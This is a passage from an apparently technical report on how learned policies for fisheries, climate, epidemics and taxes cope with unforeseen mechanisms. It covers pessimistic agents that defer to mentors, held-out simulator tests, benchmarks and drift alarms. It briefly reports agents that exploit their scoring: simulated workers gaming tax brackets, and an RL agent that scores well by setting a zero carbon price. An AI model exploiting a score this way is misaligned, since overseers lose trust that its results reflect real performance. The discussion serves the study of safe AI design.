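A manager can't simply copy this. Surviving lineages have passed a very long test, but most lineages die out, and even trilobites did after more than 200 million years. The robustness belongs mainly to life as a whole, whereas a country with one cod stock needs that stock to last. Running the filter in simulators makes the failures harmless, but then it tests only for mishaps that someone has programmed. Lehman and colleagues suggest that language models could invent stranger scenarios, but acknowledge that training on these is still a form of anticipation. They knew of no work that had directly used open-ended search to solve the problem.

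Large models trained on enough varied data may cope with new situations anyway, which would make all of this unnecessary. Lehman and colleagues accept that this approach has been remarkably successful and call the remaining failures "a moving target". Their examples included invented references, unreliable AI agents and poor results on ARC, a set of puzzles that test skills training data hardly cover. They wrote in January 2025, when models were already getting better at ARC, and AI has since advanced so much that these failures are weak evidence about today's best systems.

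Their more lasting argument is about an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by size and shape. It then finds an unfamiliar kind whose measurements fall within the edible range. If the agent is a network, it may extend the pattern and eat the mushroom, although leaving it alone would be wiser. But a person who leaves it alone is also generalising, from the wider knowledge that strange mushrooms can kill, and a model trained on enough human writing contains that knowledge too.

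The case for broad training is therefore much stronger for large general models than for the small networks that now plan reserves and quotas. CAPTAIN, for example, was trained mostly on one family of artificial landscapes. But no amount of training text can replace missing observations.

### Agents that avoid what has never happened

Researchers have also tried to design agents that are cautious about the unfamiliar. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that starts with some weight on every model in a huge class, such as every world a computer program could simulate, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects the most probable models, in order, until they cover a share β of the total weight, then picks the policy whose worst case across those models is best. The agent lets a mentor, either a person or a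 trusted policy, act in its place when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every action of its own has a worst-case value of zero.

Suppose the fleet has never caught more than 150 tonnes in a year. The true model of the fishery has a twin that makes the same predictions until the catch exceeds 150 tonnes, and predicts zero reward from then on. Past data fit both equally well, so the twin's weight stays at a constant fraction, c, of the true model's weight. If β is high enough, the agent's set of models includes the twin, and exceeding 150 tonnes has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers, without having been told that large catches are dangerous or why.

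Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of the agent being the first to cause such an event is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the starting weight on the true model. If w is 40% and c is 1/100, keeping this chance below 5% requires a β of 99.98%. The reweighting methods used in robust training could not do this, because they leave an event at zero if the nominal model does. Here every disaster that a program in the class can recognise has some weight from the start.

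Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result with a simpler design. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If it thinks a permanent disaster has probability p, the value it expects is at most

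1 − (L + 1)p

A mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to −1. With L at 999, a disaster probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger a handover. The agent also hands over at random, less and less often, to learn from its mentors.

The safety theorem states that the optimising part of the agent will never be the first to trigger an event E if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the L required, and ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand. A catch above 150 tonnes is easy to recognise. A catch that will starve the seals in eight years is not, and an L large enough to prevent it would make the agent afraid of almost everything.

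Both proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. This is a mild assumption if the hypotheses include every computable world, but then no computer can carry out the calculation in practice. A version that could run would need far fewer hypotheses, which might not include the true world.

The performance guarantees also need far more time than a fishery has. Cohen and Hutter prove only that their agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, with no limit on how long this takes. Ebtekar and Cohen give a rate, but their schedule suits an agent that makes many thousands of decisions. With one decision a year and γ at 0.95, the agent has a one-in-three chance of starting a mentoring period in year 27, and each period lasts about 11 years, so the mentor would run the fishery for roughly five years out of six.

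### Who could be the mentor?

The theorems rely on the mentor for the hardest part of the problem, which is never causing a disaster. If the mentor does cause one, the guarantee no longer covers that disaster, and the agent may treat the mentor's action as a precedent. It is hard to name anyone who will never cause a disaster in an ecosystem that nobody fully understands.

Experienced managers are the natural choice of mentor, but they also set the quotas for northern cod before the stock collapsed. An agent that defers to a mentor might be running the small fishery when the unseen predator arrives. It is used to taking 100 tonnes from a stock of 500, but taking 100 from a stock of 400 may be new, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would stop and defer. That helps because it raises the alarm while most of the fish are still alive. But if the mentor trusts the old model and approves 100 tonnes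 again, the agent has gained nothing by deferring.

A simple rule such as constant escapement might be a better mentor, because its safety depends on fewer assumptions. Long-established local practice has also survived many surprises, at least while boats and climate stay much as they were. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the mentor only has to know one safe action, which is easier than recognising every danger.

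The agent can have several mentors and learns to do about as well as the best of them. Adding fishers, biologists and a cautious rule as mentors would therefore raise its performance but weaken its safety, because the safety guarantee requires that no mentor ever causes the disaster.

### What caution costs, and when no action is safe

An agent that avoids everything new also avoids improvements. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve anything its mentors couldn't. In Boettiger's overfished example, letting the stock grow from 500 tonnes to 800 would be unprecedented, so the agent would leave it at 500 and give up 101 tonnes a year. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

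Caution can also hurt people. Closing a fishery is usually the safest choice for the fish, but the northern cod closure put tens of thousands of people out of work. If the model is right, a 10% harvest rate in the small fishery means catching 750 fewer tonnes of fish over 30 years. Whether the added safety justifies that loss depends on what else the community lives on.

In some systems even the most cautious-looking action is dangerous. Putting out every forest fire lets dead wood build up until nobody can stop the next fire. Leaving a newly arrived species alone while biologists study it may let it spread too far to remove. In the climate models that Rennels and colleagues compared, waiting was the costlier mistake. An agent that avoids novelty doesn't help in such cases, because continuing as before leads to the disaster.

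Interest rates are another example. Suppose a central bank responds to confusing data by holding its rate fixed, and inflation rises by one point. The real interest rate, which is the bank's rate minus inflation, then falls by one point. In the backward-looking model that Levin and Williams used, this raises the output gap by 0.1 points in the following quarter, and each point of output gap then adds 0.14 points to inflation. Past inflation carries over in full, so inflation keeps rising until the bank raises its rate. The bank also can't try different rates in different regions, because a country has only one policy rate. It can change that rate in small steps and watch the effects, provided the steps are large enough to keep up with inflation.

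## Testing a policy in worlds it was not trained on

A country has only one economy and perhaps one cod stock, so most policy testing has to take place in simulators. A policy usually does well in the simulators it was trained in. A harder test uses a held-out world, a simulator with a mechanism that none of the training simulators had. This mechanism is an unknown unknown for the policy, even though the tester knows about it.

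### How to run the test

1. Build several simulators that differ in structure. For the small fishery, one might have a predator, another a mating threshold, and a third a survey that reads too high when the fish gather.
2. Choose one mechanism and remove it from every simulator used for training, including those used to choose settings or decide when to stop.
3. Train the policy on what remains, and tune a simple rule, such as a constant harvest rate, on the same simulators.
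4. Freeze both. A policy with memory may still respond to what it observes, but nobody retrains it.
5. Run both many times in the world that has the mechanism, giving them only the data a real manager would have.
6. Record how often the stock collapses, the worst result and the regret. Then put the mechanism back, remove a different one and start again.

Suppose the held-out mechanism in the small fishery is the mating threshold at 200 tonnes. Each run also includes one die-off, which kills between 40% and 80% of the fish, with every share in that range equally likely. The training worlds have the same die-offs but no threshold. Suppose the learned policy has rediscovered constant escapement of 500 tonnes, and tuning has set the simple rule at 20%. The table adds two lower harvest rates for comparison:

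| Rule | Usual yearly catch (tonnes) | Collapses in training worlds | Collapses in the held-out world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, leaving 500 tonnes | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| Harvest rate of 20% | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| Harvest rate of 15% | 94 | 0% | 30% |
| Harvest rate of 10% | 75 | 0% | 17% |

A stock of 500 tonnes falls below the threshold if the die-off kills more than 60% of it, which happens in half the runs. The stock collapses as often under the simple rule as under the network, so the network's flexibility isn't the cause. Both rules came from training models in which any remaining stock recovered, so nothing in training showed that a small stock was dangerous.

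Regret measures how much more the best policy would have achieved in the same world, which collapse frequency doesn't show. If a die-off kills 70% of the fish after ten years, the learned policy lands 1,000 tonnes and then nothing. A 10% harvest rate lands about 1,930 tonnes over 30 years in the same world, so the learned policy's regret is at least 930 tonnes. But if 92% of the fish died of natural causes every year, as adult northern cod did at the worst point of their collapse, every policy would lose the stock, so regret would be small and the collapse would be weak evidence about the policy.

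A held-out world also no longer works as a test once designers use it to improve the policy, because it is then a training world. One safeguard is to have a separate team build a few final worlds and run the policy in them only once.

### Management strategy evaluation

Fisheries scientists have tested harvest rules in simulation for more than thirty years, a practice called management strategy evaluation. The International Whaling Commission's scientists did much of the early work. A simulator called an operating model represents the real fishery. Each simulated year, it produces the survey and catch data that an agency would receive, including errors. The candidate rule turns these data into a catch limit, the operating model removes the catch, and the next year begins. Because the rule never receives the true size of the stock, the test also covers mistakes in measuring it.

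Atlantic bluefin tuna went through this process before ICCAT adopted its management procedure in 2022. The main set of 48 operating models came from combining different answers to four questions:

| Uncertainty | Versions |
|---|---|
| How many young fish there are, and whether that number shifts | 3 |
| Age at spawning and natural death rate | 2 |
| Size of the eastern and western populations | 4 |
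| How much weight to give to data on the lengths of fish | 2 |

ICCAT wanted each stock to have at least a 60% chance of being neither depleted nor overfished, and at most a 15% chance of falling below a danger level. The scientists also tested the candidate policies in less likely worlds. In one, fleets caught 20% more than their limits. In another, the number of young fish shifted at a different time, which is close to the failure Carruthers feared for the tuna networks.

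This test is demanding by the standards of most research on learned policies, but the 48 models differ mainly in their parameter values. They all describe how two populations grow, mix and die in the same way, and none includes the prey that tuna eat, so they don't cover a collapse of herring. Management procedures therefore usually include agreed signs that the fishery has left the tested range.

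### Thirteen wins out of thirteen

Epidemic control offers more learned policies to examine. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026) reviews 13 studies in which a program learned when to impose lockdowns, school closures or other restrictions, and concludes that the learned policies outperformed the alternatives in every study. Some margins were large. In a simulation of King County, in the US state of Washington, a learned policy kept the peak of infections below 30 cases, while less adaptive policies let it reach 1,447 to 1,857. Strict policies kept the peak slightly lower still, but at a higher economic cost.

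A perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose their own simulators, goals and comparison policies. One team compared its policy only with two other learning algorithms. Another compared trained agents with untrained ones, and training lowered the average probability of infection in its largest network only from 0.821 to 0.780. These results don't show that a learned policy beats a sensible simple rule, such as closing schools when hospital admissions pass a well-chosen level. Other studies made stronger comparisons. One tested its policy against handcrafted rules and imitations of Swedish and Italian policy. Another found the best possible school closures by exhaustive search and showed that its learned policy came close.

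Another weakness was that the robustness checks mostly changed parameter values. Several teams varied R₀, the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. One tried 1.8 and 2.4, and another used values from 7.5 to 8.5. These are tests of known unknowns. The review lists only one study that changed the model's structure, by adding a stage in which people are infected but not yet infectious. Two studies reported no robustness checks.

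Bolshov and Chumachenko call the gap between simulation and reality a critical limitation. Most of the models set compliance with restrictions in advance, but real people may tire of restrictions. In one of the two exceptions, cooperation depends on whether people receive necessities, and in the other, fatigue from past restrictions builds up. A policy that relies on a long lockdown could do well in the models with preset compliance but fail once people stopped obeying it.

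### Tests that are less independent than they look

If a team retrains a policy before testing it, as in the *Pretty darn good control* experiments, the test reveals little about the finished policy. A test world can also share the training world's assumptions. In *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2025) trained simulated countries to choose climate policies. Their climate simulator, CICERO-SCM, was too slow for millions of training steps, so they used 20,000 possible paths of future emissions to train a neural network to imitate it about 1,000 times faster. After training the countries with this network, the team replayed 1,000 of the resulting emission paths in CICERO-SCM. The two models' rankings of the paths were almost identical, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement).

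This is good evidence that the imitation is accurate enough for training. But the replay only compares the imitation with CICERO-SCM, so it can't detect CICERO-SCM's own errors about the climate. The test also did not involve unfamiliar emissions, because the team sensibly designed the examples to cover more than the countries could do. Emissions growth could vary by 7.5% a year in the examples, while the countries could change it by only 5%. Lassen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the simulator's calibration, and suggest doing so to prepare for tipping points.

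### What GCAM-Gym measures

*GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark for programs that search for carbon prices. It uses GCAM, a large simulator that links energy, water, land, climate and the economy. A policy is a series of seven global carbon prices, one for each five-year period from 2025 to 2060. The score penalises warming, the estimated cost of the policy, unequal emissions per person across regions and jumps in electricity prices.

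The team compared seven systems in three settings, with ten repetitions each, for a total of 3,210 attempted simulations. These are the results for the setting that looks at whether a policy meets a 2°C target, and at what cost:

| System | Best score (higher is better) | Simulations completed | Repetitions that met 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary search | −0.708 | 194 of 240 | 10 of 10 |
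| Bayesian search started by a language model | −0.847 | 178 of 240 | 10 of 10 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | −0.850 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 10 |
| Bayesian search | −0.900 | 191 of 240 | 10 of 10 |
| Random search | −0.918 | 179 of 240 | 8 of 10 |
| Language model setting prices step by step | −1.045 | 24 of 30 | 6 of 10 |
| Three fixed price schedules | −1.229 | 10 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

Each repetition keeps only the best of up to 24 attempts, and the table averages the middle half of those results. These scores therefore measure how well a system searches a simulator it can query repeatedly. A government would have only one attempt, in a world that differs from the simulator. Zhang and colleagues ran every system in a single configuration of GCAM, so none of the scores shows how a price path found in one world would perform in another.

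The reinforcement learning entry comes closest to a held-out test. The team trained its agents in a crude approximation of GCAM, then froze them and ran them in GCAM itself. The agents set a carbon price of zero in all 150 runs across the three settings, and the recorded temperature in 2060 was always 2.26°C. They still outscored ordinary Bayesian search in the table because a price of zero incurs no policy cost, so a reader could not tell from the score alone that the policy did nothing.

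Zhang and colleagues also found faults in the simulation software. For one policy from the Bayesian search, the software recorded a temperature of −0.66°C in 2060. When the team switched off a faulty checking routine, the same policy ended at 1.96°C. They don't know how such errors affected the ranking, and say that a valid comparison would need new searches. These errors are a bigger problem for a search than for a single simulation, because an impossibly cold planet gets no penalty for warming, so the search favours policies that trigger the error. CMA-ES may well be the best of these methods, but the faults make that uncertain.

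### A fishery benchmark with the right formula

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, includes a benchmark with the same growth formula as the small fishery. If one unit of stock is 100 tonnes, r and K match as well. Growth varies at random by about 30 tonnes a year, and the score is profit. Fishing at the maximum sustainable yield would earn 1.9 units of profit a year, or 950 over the 500 years of each run. Rawat measured regret against an "oracle", a policy computed with the true model, and averaged it over 20 runs:

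| Method | Regret after 500 years |
|---|---|
| Estimates r and K, then solves for the best policy | 14 |
| Estimates r, K, the price and the cost, then solves for the best policy | 15 |
| Q-learning, which learns the value of each catch at each stock size | 275 |
| Fixed quota of 50 tonnes | 447 |
| Genetic algorithm that evolves fixed quotas | 706 |
| Fleet that maximises each year's profit | 753 |

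The two leading methods already had the correct growth formula, so they only had to estimate a few numbers. On average, their final estimates were within 2% of the true value for r and within 3% for K. The table is a fair test of how much profit each method loses while it learns, when the structure of the model is right. Rawat acknowledges that the design favours methods with the right structure. The table doesn't show how the two leading methods would perform if the fish had a mating threshold.

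The simulator also stopped any fleet from catching more than 150 tonnes a year, a limit calculated from the true r and K. Even so, the profit-maximising fleet emptied the fishery within about 15 years. The fixed quota of 50 tonnes is also a weak baseline, because it is only half of what the stock can sustain. A harvest rate or an escapement target tuned on the same data would have been a stronger baseline for Q-learning.

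Another of Rawat's experiments shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Several methods had 500 steps to learn to restock a two-stage supply chain. A deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each order, ended with costs of about 211 per period. Ordering the average of past demand cost 106, and applying a standard stock-keeping rule at each stage cost less than 10. A neural network that learned a model of the supply chain, and started with the right form of ordering rule, had costs of 8. The Q-network could easily have seemed good at the job if it had been compared only with other poorly trained networks.

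### Putting real people in the economy

In economics, a tester can replace simulated people with real ones. Real people can do things the designers never thought to program, so the test can reveal behaviour missing from the simulation without anyone having to identify it beforehand.

*The AI Economist* (2020) describes a tax policy that a program learned in a small simulated economy. Four workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. Each learns to earn as much as possible for as little labour as possible. At the same time, a planner learns to set taxes that maximise equality multiplied by total income. It sets rates for seven income brackets in each of ten periods and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner's policy scored 16% higher on this measure than the next best policy, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that derives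 tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people respond to tax.

The simulated workers lowered their taxes by alternating between periods of high and low income, although nobody had programmed them to do so. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), the later journal version, reports that the learned taxes kept their advantage despite this behaviour. Simulations can therefore reveal some unexpected responses to a policy, as long as the simulator allows the necessary actions.

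The team then recruited American workers online and paid each $5 plus a performance bonus of up to $10. Groups of four played five-minute games under different taxes, including a fixed schedule taken from the AI planner. The researchers did not retrain the planner, but they disabled trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. They also cut the income limits of the tax brackets to a third to match people's lower earnings.

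In the first batch, in which 58 people played 51 games, the 16% lead disappeared. The AI's schedule was about as good as the Saez formula at balancing equality and income, and its advantage was statistically significant only against having no taxes. In the second batch, in which 51 people played 60 games, it did significantly better than every alternative on another measure, which gives more weight to the welfare of people who end up with less.

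The participants also blocked one another from reaching resources and trapped rivals in corners, which the simulated workers had not done in training. The absence of trade may have encouraged this behaviour.

Two choices make the result harder to interpret. The team excluded 14 of 125 games because total income was below 1,000 coins, after seeing signs of lost connections and idle players in some games. But a failed tax policy would also produce low income, so a test of robustness should remove games only for confirmed technical faults. The team also reports that planners whose tax rates were more random transferred less well to people. If the team learned this before choosing the schedule, the trial was not a fully independent test.

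### A rule that expected rational players

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer et al., 2022) describes a cleaner experiment. Four players each receive coins every round and decide how many to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60%. A rule then divides the fund among them. One player always receives 10 coins a round. The other three all receive the same amount as each other, which is 10 in the equal version and less in the others. If the rule gives the richest player too little, that player stops contributing and everyone's returns fall.

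The team first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in pilot games. A second program learned a rule that would win the votes of these imitations. The rule rewards players for the share of their own coins that they contribute, but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. New groups of people then played under this rule and a rival, and voted for the one they preferred:

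| Rival rule | Vote for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Payment in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Payment in proportion to the share of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A learned rule trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 62.4% |

A test of the fourth rival with 736 people provides the best evidence on behaviour missing from the simulation. This rival was trained the same way, but with simulated players who only maximised their own returns. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid mostly the poorer three. The richest player quickly stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, even though the rule should have been popular with the majority. When all four players started with the same amount, the two learned rules did equally well, so the wrong model of people did harm only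 in the unequal setting.

Under the most unequal conditions, the winning rule's share of the vote against the third rival fell to 47.4%, which was not reliably different from a tie. The first three experiments, with 4,776 participants, provide far more evidence than the tax trials, but that evidence is about a game that takes half an hour and pays at most £8.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews both projects and describes a circular problem. Designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but they can't observe how people behave under that rule until it exists. A model trained on past behaviour can predict poorly under other conditions, especially when a whole group switches from one pattern of behaviour to another. One remedy is to work in cycles. In a later version of the game, researchers began with a random rule, then repeatedly collected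 votes, trained models to imitate the players and improved the rule. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

Repeated trials bring new behaviour into the training data, but they don't protect a rule from players who set out to exploit it. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that a determined participant might disrupt a learned rule, or behave strategically during the trials to influence what the program learns. They describe the field as being at the proof-of-concept stage. Unlike participants in these games, real taxpayers have years to look for loopholes, and they can hire accountants, move abroad or vote the government out.

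### What 60 successes out of 60 can prove

Suppose a fishing policy keeps the stock alive in all 60 of the held-out worlds in which it is tested. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be

(1 − p)⁶⁰

The probability of seeing no failures in 60 worlds equals 5% when the failure rate p is about 4.9%. A higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. In general, n worlds without a failure give an upper limit of roughly 3/n. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 worlds without a failure. A single failure among the 60 would raise the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%.

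The calculation assumes that the worlds are independent draws. But 60 worlds may be only six mechanisms, each with ten sets of growth rates. If the mechanism determines whether the policy fails, the tester has only six independent results, and the limit rises to 39%. Running one world 60 times with different weather gives even weaker evidence, because it tests only one mechanism.

Choosing among many policies also weakens the result. If a team tests 100 policies that each fail in 5% of worlds, about five will survive all 60 by luck, and the team could present any of these as having a perfect record. To get a valid limit on the failure rate, the team would have to choose one policy and test it again in new worlds.

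The hardest assumption to defend is that the real fishery resembles a random draw from the same source as the test worlds. Those worlds contain only mechanisms that somebody thought of, understood well enough to program and had the computing power to simulate. A real fishery can also be affected by natural processes and human inventions that nobody foresaw or could simulate.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the real fishery contains an important mechanism unlike any in the test worlds, and let f be the policy's failure rate when it does. The overall failure rate could then be as high as

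0.7 × 4.9% + 0.3 × f

If nothing is known about f, it could be 100%, which gives an overall limit of about 33%. A million more test worlds from the same source would shrink the first term almost to zero but leave the second at up to 30%. Reducing the second term requires new kinds of worlds, or a reason to think the policy would survive mechanisms nobody has listed. One such reason would be that the policy automatically lowers the catch as the stock falls.

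The mismatch can also make a policy look worse than it is. Testers who deliberately choose harsh mechanisms may record a failure rate far above the real one. A failure in a held-out world is still useful even if the worlds were not drawn at random, because the manager can ask biologists and fishers whether that specific failure could happen in their fishery.

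## Detecting model failure in use and changing course

No set of test worlds covers every mechanism, so a manager also has to watch for signs that the model is failing once a policy is setting real catches. The most direct check is to forecast next year's stock with the model used to train the policy, then compare the forecast with the count. In the small fishery, the model predicts 100 tonnes of growth from a stock of 500 tonnes. When the unseen predator cuts r from 0.4 to 0.3, the stock grows by only 75 tonnes, so the count should be 25 tonnes below the forecast.

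That would be obvious if surveys were exact. Suppose instead that survey noise gives the difference between each year's count and the forecast a standard deviation of 25 tonnes. The count will then fall at least 25 tonnes below the forecast in about one year in six, even if the model is right. If the manager reacts only to a count at least 50 tonnes below the forecast, a false alarm comes once in 44 years on average, and the predator goes unnoticed for about six years. Any detection method has to trade missed changes against false alarms.

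### Recognising the unfamiliar

AI researchers have mostly studied this trade-off with images and other data that arrive one case at a time. Dietterich's group at Oregon State trained a program to recognise 54 kinds of freshwater insect, which biologists count to judge a stream's health. Real samples also contain twigs, leaves and other species, and the program assigned each of these to one of the 54 kinds. The group then had it reject any image it classified with low confidence. At the threshold where it accepted novel objects at the same rate as it rejected familiar insects, that rate was more than 20%.

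An anomaly detector is a separate program that scores how much a new case differs from the training data. In the printed version of his presidential address, Dietterich reported a test in which a detector learned the letters A and B and then had to flag the other 24 as unfamiliar. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs. An agency that ran such a detector once a year would suspend its policy in half of the years when nothing was wrong.

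Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, reviewed what researchers had learned since. Researchers usually measure a detector by the chance that it scores a random novel case higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one test with 80 familiar kinds of image and 20 novel ones, two standard methods applied to a neural network's internal features scored 0.51 and 0.44. A simpler method, which treats an image as novel if the network responds weakly to it, scored 0.72, and its scores across benchmarks range from 0.73 to 0.91. Even 0.91 is modest, because if the scores for familiar and novel cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that good must reject about 40% of familiar cases to miss only 5% of novel ones.

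According to Dietterich, this happens because these networks detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. An elephant with wings still has a trunk and tusks, so the network would classify it as an ordinary elephant. A network trained to set quotas from the size of the stock would similarly miss new features, because its training gave it no reason to represent anything but stock size. Dietterich expected large general models to do better, since they learn from nearly everything people have recorded. But even a very good model can't detect a predator that has no effect on the data it receives.

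Detection is easier if the manager can wait for several observations. The manager can then use change-point detection to look for the moment when data start to come from a different distribution, for example by comparing the latest k observations with the k before them. This delays detection by about k observations. The delay may be a fraction of a second for a camera, but a fishery surveyed once a year, with k set to five, needs ten years of data for its first comparison.

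### Adding up small misses

The predator's effect is small each year but always in the same direction, so the manager can add up the misses. The cumulative sum, or cusum, is a method from factory quality control that does this. Each year, the manager divides the shortfall by its standard deviation, subtracts an allowance of 0.5 and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + shortfall/25 − 0.5)

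When the model is right, shortfalls average zero and the allowance keeps pulling the total back down. When growth is 25 tonnes short every year, the total rises by about 0.5 a year until it passes a threshold and sets off the alarm. *XCHART Statement*, part of the manual for the statistics software SAS, tabulates how long this takes on average. The first row below gives the single-year alarm for comparison:

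| Alarm | Years to detect a lasting 25-tonne shortfall | Years between false alarms | The same, if surpluses also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One count 50 tonnes below forecast | 6.3 | 44 | 22 |
| Cusum, threshold 3 | 6.4 | 118 | 59 |
| Cusum, threshold 4 | 8.4 | 335 | 168 |
| Cusum, threshold 5 | 10.4 | 931 | 465 |

With a threshold of 3, the cusum is as fast as the single-year alarm and has fewer than half the false alarms.

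These averages are based on a constant shortfall of 25 tonnes, but under a fixed quota of 100 tonnes the shortfall shrinks. The predator eats a quarter of each year's growth, and a smaller stock grows less, so the shortfall drops to 22 tonnes in year 7 and 15 tonnes in year 11. Without noise, the total passes 3 in year 7, when 306 tonnes of fish are left, and 4 in year 10, when 182 tonnes are left. It peaks at about 4.2 in year 11 and never reaches 5. Survey errors might push it over 5, but they might equally keep it below 5 until the fish are gone in year 13.

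A rule that adjusts the harvest to the size of the stock gives the alarm more time. At a constant harvest rate of 20%, the stock levels off instead of collapsing, so the shortfall never drops below 22 tonnes. The total passes 5 in year 11, when about 370 tonnes are still in the water.

A second indicator can help more than a lower threshold. Suppose the manager also counts young fish, and the predator reduces that count by one standard deviation too. If the noise in the two indicators is independent, averaging the standardised shortfalls keeps the signal and reduces the noise, so the shift becomes 1.4 standard deviations. At a threshold of 5, the average time to detect a lasting shift falls from 10.4 years to about six, without increasing false alarms. Under the fixed quota, if both signals shrink together, the total passes 5 in year 6, when 339 tonnes remain.

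But the manager has to choose that indicator without knowing what will go wrong. Averaging it with one the predator doesn't affect would lengthen the wait to about 19 years. Keeping a separate total for each indicator avoids this, but roughly doubles the false alarms.

The manager also needs to keep an unchanged copy of the original model for these comparisons. A model that is refit every year can keep forecasting accurately while the fishery gets worse, as in Boettiger's overfished example, and then the alarm will not go off.

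### Exceptional circumstances

Fisheries agencies have written alarms of this kind into their rules. A management procedure usually has an "exceptional circumstances" clause that lets managers set aside the catch limit the procedure calculates. One Angler's Voyage's *ICCAT Increases Western Atlantic Bluefin Quota, to Mixed Reviews* (2025), a post on a fishing blog, quotes the clause for Atlantic bluefin tuna, which has three triggers: evidence that the stock or fishery is in a state that the tests did not treat as plausible, data that are missing or no longer suitable, and catches above the limit. The first trigger is the closest to a test for unknown unknowns.

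Most agencies check it by comparing each new abundance index with the range that their simulators predicted. MERA's *Background to Management Performance and Auxilliary Indicators*, which documents a software package for evaluating fisheries, describes a method by Tom Carruthers and Adrian Hordyk that considers several kinds of data together. It measures how far a combination of observations lies from the simulated ones, using the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the way the observations normally move together. For two indicators x and y, in standard deviations from their means, with a correlation of ρ, the squared distance is

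(x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose survey counts and commercial catch rates have a correlation of 0.8 in the simulations. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2.5, which is unremarkable. If the catch rate is 1.5 above and the survey count 1.5 below, it is 22.5, which should happen by chance about once in 77,000 years, even though neither reading would look odd alone. This could mean that skippers are still finding the last shoals of a shrinking stock, as may have happened with northern cod.

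Carruthers's code for this method, *Ancillary Indicators*, reports the method's false positive rate and its power, meaning how often it detects a real difference. The code calculates power from a second simulator in which something has changed, so the result applies to changes that somebody has simulated. The power against an unlisted mechanism could be higher or lower.

South Africa has one of the longest records of using such clauses. De Moor and colleagues (2022), whose abstract appears in SAFMC's *MSE Case Studies and Literature* (2023), review three decades of simulation-tested procedures for seven commercial species. For the first two decades, the minister approved almost every recommended catch limit unchanged. In the third, managers departed from the procedures several times after a stock moved outside the range scientists had tested.

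Some surprises are good. For southern bluefin tuna, scientists decided that an unusually high catch rate in 2025 was an exceptional circumstance, according to notes from CCSBT, the commission that manages the species. The commission considered their advice when it set a catch limit of 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027–2029. For North Atlantic albacore, scientists check for exceptional circumstances every year and have not invoked the clause recently, according to ICCAT's *NALB MSE*.

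Deciding whether an exceptional-circumstances clause applies can be hard, as it was for Atlantic bluefin tuna. In 2025 scientists had a new estimate of the western stock, from a method that uses DNA to match adult fish with their offspring. They compared about 9,000 adults with 4,000 larvae, found 56 matches, and estimated the spawning stock in 2018 at about 21,000 tonnes. This was within the range of the 48 operating models but higher than in most of them. Some scientists thought such an advance in knowledge was an exceptional circumstance, while others thought a value inside the tested range could not be one. A working group left the question open in April (ICCAT 2025), and the scientists never reached a consensus.

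Without one, the procedure's limit of 2,568 tonnes should have applied. But ICCAT (2025) notes that catches up to 120% of that limit do not count as exceptional. After days of negotiation, the commission set the limit at 3,081.6 tonnes, exactly 20% higher. The EU said that this stretched the scientific advice to the maximum. The stock is probably in little danger, since the new estimate was high and the scientists had tested the procedure with catches 20% over the limit. The bigger problem is that the quota now includes the whole tolerance for overruns, so any catch above the quota also exceeds the tolerance.

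### Monitoring for threats nobody has named

All these alarms depend on what an agency measures. Targeted monitoring collects the data needed to answer a specific question, such as which of two models of duck hunting is right. Surveillance monitoring records many things in case one of them shows something important. Critics say surveillance is a poor use of scarce money because it has little statistical power and its results aren't tied to specific actions.

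*Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns* (Wintle, Runge and Bekessy, 2010) describes cases in which surveillance proved useful. Tasmania had counted mammals by spotlight along its roads every year since 1975, partly to monitor threatened species. When a contagious facial cancer appeared in Tasmanian devils, these records let researchers link the disease to falling numbers without waiting for a new study. Routine counts of threatened bats in the eastern United States similarly confirmed how fast white-nose disease was killing them, after landowners had noticed it. In both cases the old data were most useful for confirming a suspicion quickly. Targeted work can also lead to unexpected discoveries, as when a study of how logging affects nutrients in a New Hampshire forest helped link air pollution to acid rain.

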